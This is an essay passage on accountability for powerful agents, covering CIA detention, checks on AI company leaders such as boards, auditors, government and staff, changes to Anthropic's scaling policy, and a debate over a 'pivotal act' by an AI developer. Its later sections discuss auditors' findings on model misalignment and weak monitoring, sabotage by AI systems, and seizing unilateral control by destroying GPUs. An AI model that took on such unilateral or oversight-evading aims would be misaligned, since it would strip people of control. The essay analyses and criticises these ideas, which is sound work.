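No court could force the United States to close the prisons, but the CIA still needed other governments to host them. Pressure from host governments or public exposure forced it to move its prisoners out of all but one of the countries where it set up prisons. The programme cost well over $300 million excluding staff, and that figure includes millions in cash for foreign officials. In 2023 a military judge ruled that CIA torture had tainted the confession of a man accused of bombing an American warship, and threw the confession out.

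The damage to alliances is harder to judge. The committee found that the programme had strained relations with allies. The CIA disputes this, though it concedes that one partner stopped sharing information that might lead to someone's secret detention. It points out that cooperation against terrorism grew substantially after 2001. But cooperation might have grown faster without the programme.

The people who made the decisions bore very little of this. The CIA agreed in 2007 to cover the legal liability of the psychologists' company, and had spent more than $1 million on this by 2014. A powerful state can therefore suffer serious harm from breaking a rule without that harm deterring its officials. An impartial official would have counted the harm anyway, and some of it was foreseeable. In the autumn of 2001 senior CIA officers warned in a memorandum that exposure would become more likely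 the longer the agency held prisoners, and that it could turn public opinion against both the host country and the United States. They recommended using a military base instead.

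## Leaders of AI companies

The head of a company that builds advanced AI answers mainly to a board and investors, and governments have only recently begun to intervene. The officials who ran the CIA's programme answered, at least on paper, to a president, a congressional committee and an inspector general. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If they are right about the risk, a mistake by either of them could do more harm than anything the CIA or FTX did.

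### Who can stop them

Several groups of outsiders had some hold over these leaders in late 2026.

| Who | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Dismiss the chief executive | Staff and investors may refuse to accept its decision |
| Investors | Elect directors, sell shares, withhold money | They profit from speed, and some founders hold most of the votes |
| Staff | Object, warn the public, leave | Many own shares, and those who object most are the likeliest to leave |
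| Outside auditors | Inspect evidence and publish criticism | The company decides what they see and can remove passages |
| US government | Block or delay a model | It acts under rules that it has not published |

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Anthropic also set up a trust to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

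### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015. By 2023 it did its commercial work through a subsidiary, but the charity's board still controlled the whole organization and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. Altman had pointed to the board's power to fire him as a reason to trust the company.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did. It soon offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it even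 though he had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could reverse its decision without a court, because OpenAI could not work without them and they preferred him to the directors. In Myerson's model, a ruler depends on captains who judge him by whether he pays them. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Many were probably also loyal to Altman or thought the mission would suffer without him. Whatever their motives, the employees had the power to decide the matter, rather than the people the board existed to protect.

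A better-prepared board might have won. The directors refused for days to explain themselves, even to senior staff, although they had evidence. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memorandum accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of this finding, so outsiders can't judge whether the directors were right. The episode is therefore better evidence of how hard it was to hold Altman to account than of whether his return did harm.

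### OpenAI's board since then

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Microsoft held about 27%. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the charity's control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

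The attorneys general also obtained promises about safety. A committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, and its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board. On safety questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. These terms are stronger than the old ones in one respect, because public officials outside the company now have a stake in them. But the two boards began with nearly the same members, including Altman, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The new terms also do not address the problem that defeated the board in 2023, because a committee that halted a valuable model would still need the staff to accept its decision.

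### Auditors whom the companies hire

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

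Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord nonbinding. Each company in the accord picks its own auditor, and the main penalty for a bad report is embarrassment, whereas Brazil's mayors faced government auditors and possible prosecution.

Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI models, show what such auditors can and can't do. In October 2026, METR reviewed a claim from one of Anthropic's regular risk reports that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently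 ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, which counts in its favour. But it is easier for a company to leave a review alone when the reviewer agrees with its main conclusion, and nobody knows what Anthropic would do if a reviewer disagreed.

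METR later received much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement where they once had to trust Anthropic's, which is better only because METR has less reason to be optimistic.

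METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Such criticism can improve a leader's judgement, but it can't stop a leader who ignores it.

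### A government that acts under secret rules

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and let them return on 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how, also in June, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration. No board or auditor has shown comparable power over either company.

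President Trump had issued an executive order that month on sharing new models with the government. Just Security pointed out that the order did not require companies to get a licence, and that the administration could not lawfully have required one without authority from Congress. But a company that has seen the government take a rival's product off the market has good reason to share its models voluntarily. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

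The government reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or who has access to it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework.

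Government oversight, the strongest check on AI companies, is less valuable when its rules are secret. In the break-even model, overseers help only if they can tell harmful acts from useful ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the order against Anthropic was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. The government was already in dispute with the company, so it was hard to tell whether officials wanted to protect the public or punish the company. A chief executive who faces such officials has a reason to stay on good terms with them, whether or not that makes her products safer. The officials are also powerful agents, and few people can check their conduct while the rules stay secret.

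### Staff who resign

Employees see evidence that outsiders don't, and they can leave. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger then surged, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the essay condemning fraud after FTX collapsed and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, said his personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, but that he considered current models low-risk.

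By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, Digital Market Reports reported that month. Neither exchange shows who was right, since people who resign may be unusually worried and companies have an interest in sounding calm. But Robinson knew how OpenAI assessed its own risks, so his departure is stronger evidence than an outsider's complaint.

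Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded staff in October to leave the leading companies. A mass departure would be hard to ignore, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023. Gradual departures, however, may do the opposite of what Bengio wants. If the ten most worried members of a team of a hundred leave one at a time, the company can replace each of them, and the team becomes more confident without having learned anything. People who stay can object to particular decisions, but they may also get used to the company's way of thinking, as Caroline Ellison did at Alameda.

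Companies can also make it expensive for employees to speak out. In 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the threat. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, has since given some protection to employees who report catastrophic risks.

The power of staff depends on how much the company needs them, and AI may reduce that need. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If models could do the work of the whole research staff, a threat by 700 people to resign, which proved to be the strongest check in 2023, would become one of the weakest.

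### Anthropic's changing promise

Because outsiders can do so little, the companies' promises to restrain themselves matter more. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not implement those safeguards before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk acceptable.

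| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the promise, redefined the thresholds and allowed more time between some tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added thresholds for weapons and automated research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the kinds of insider against whom its security had to protect |
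| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the unilateral promise with public goals, risk reports and outside review |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Revised the thresholds for weapons and automated research, and the rules on redaction and review |

The promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original commitment in the same terms, but it no longer required the company's security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It took effect eight days before Anthropic released the first model to which those security rules applied.

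Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the largest change by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the company's other safety goals as public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments".

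Some of the new policy is stricter. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning about overall risk, not just its models' test results, and say whether the benefits justify that risk. If its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research had doubled the pace of progress, at least one disinterested outside expert would have to review its report. For models this capable, Anthropic also recommends that every developer adopt controls that even a chief executive could not get around. These controls would make leaders like Amodei more accountable than any current rule does, but they are in the part of the policy that Anthropic does not promise to follow if other developers don't.

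### Whether a promise its maker can revise binds anyone

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

For a consequentialist, a promise to pause is a bad one if it makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 6% if the careful company leads, 10% if it pauses alone and 2% if its pause persuades the others to join. Pausing then reduces the danger only if the others are more than 50% likely to follow. If the company has underestimated the danger of its own models, and the chance of catastrophe if it leads is really 9%, pausing is better as long as the others are more than 12.5% likely to follow. The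 decision therefore depends heavily on the company's estimate of its own safety, in which it has a large financial stake. A fixed promise is useful because it doesn't depend on that estimate.

Amodei offers a broader defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

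His critics answer that a promise is worth little if its maker can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. One complaint on Calvin's list is that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't show that the risks are acceptable. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei accepts that some of the other items were mistakes but defends the change as necessary flexibility. People had also relied on the original promise when they decided whether to work for the company or how strictly to regulate it. The foundation head's small country could make the same complaint if she stopped paying for its hospitals.

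The old promise still did some good. GovAI notes that policies like it became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable as long as it stays in the framework. But developers can revise their frameworks if they explain why, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with such laws, and that it contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally.

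The policy was a weak way for Anthropic to bind itself, because loosening it seems to have done the company little harm. Less than nine months later, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Buyers may not have known about the change, or may have liked it.

On the other hand, Anthropic has shown restraint without being required to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. He also proposed laws that would limit the speed at which AI can improve itself and give evaluators the kind of access employees have. A pause costs a newly listed company money, so it is better evidence of sincerity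 than a speech. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and a pause in general release does not by itself restrict the internal use of new models, where Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by AI systems to arise first. The laws Amodei proposed would also bind his rivals, so they would answer his objection to fixed promises.

### One decisive act

All these checks depend on the company continuing to need other people. Yudkowsky, who proposed the rule against cheating to seize power, has also argued for a plan that could end that need. In this plan, which he calls a pivotal act, whoever first controls a powerful enough AI takes an action that permanently improves humanity's prospects, usually by preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

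His argument, set out most fully in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), starts from the claim that an AI much more capable than humans would by default kill everyone. The first developer might be careful enough to avoid this, but others would reach the same point within months or a few years, and some would be careless. Restraint by the careful developer would therefore only delay the disaster. He also thinks that no weak, harmless use of AI would be enough to stop the others. His usual example of an act that would be enough is using AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train their models. He says that this example illustrates the scale of action required and is not his actual proposal.

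If the premises are true, the consequentialist case looks overwhelming, because saving everyone's life outweighs any amount of damaged property or broken law. The plan is also less of a power grab than it first appears, since the developer is supposed to stop the danger and then leave humanity time to decide its own future. But the developer would be using force against the whole world on its own judgement, and the people it overrode would have only its word that it meant to stop there.

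The AI researcher Andrew Critch replied to this line of thinking in April 2022, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions: Negative Consequences and Fallacious Arguments*. His main objection is that the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them a reason to race, hide their work and refuse to cooperate on safety. Its own staff who dislike the plan will also leave or stop trusting their colleagues. Critch accepted that the world might need a decisive change of course, but denied that a single developer had to impose it. Many institutions could bring it about together, for example if companies demonstrated the danger publicly and governments then regulated AI chips.

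A simple model shows where the two disagree. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if nobody intervenes. A pivotal act lowers it to 5% if it goes well and raises it to 70% if it goes badly, perhaps by starting a war. A developer with an 80% chance of success would reduce the risk by 22 percentage points, to 18%, by acting. But it has to form the intention years earlier, when it can't know whether it will get the opportunity. If there is a 10% chance of getting one, the intention reduces the risk by only 2.2 points on average. If rivals' reactions to the intention add 3 points whether or not the opportunity comes, the intention does more harm than good.

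With a 50% chance of an opportunity, the same intention would be worth 11 points, and Yudkowsky would be right. He would also be right if the rivals were already racing as fast as they could, since the intention could not make them go faster. Critch's argument is therefore strongest while cooperation is still possible. A developer could try to avoid provoking its rivals by keeping its intention secret, as Sidgwick might have advised. But it would then have to deceive its staff, auditors and the government, and would lose anyone who might point out that its chance of success is much lower than 80%.

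The pivotal act is the hardest case for the view that powerful agents have strong reasons to keep rules. An agent's need for partners no longer restrains her at her last move, and a pivotal act is designed to be a last move if it succeeds. Afterwards, no board could dismiss the developer, no rival could retaliate and no government could withdraw a model. The deterrent Critch describes in reply exists only because other people can anticipate the act.

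The remaining reasons to follow rules concern error, and they are strongest here. Nobody could reverse a mistake, and nobody has performed such an act before, so the developer would have no track record by which to judge its own reliability. Several companies might each be able to act alone, in which case the unilateralist's curse would apply. Yudkowsky also taught people to distrust the kind of conclusion the developer would be reaching, that its own company must take control of the world's most important technology. These reasons set a very high but finite bar for breaking the rules. If a developer really knew that everyone would die unless it broke them, a consequentialist could not tell it to follow them.

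Yudkowsky has since turned his public efforts to an international agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI. In 2023 he called for such an agreement and said governments should be willing to destroy data centres that break it. He and Nate Soares made the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). This plan still relies on force, but governments would use it under a published rule, against violators who had warning.
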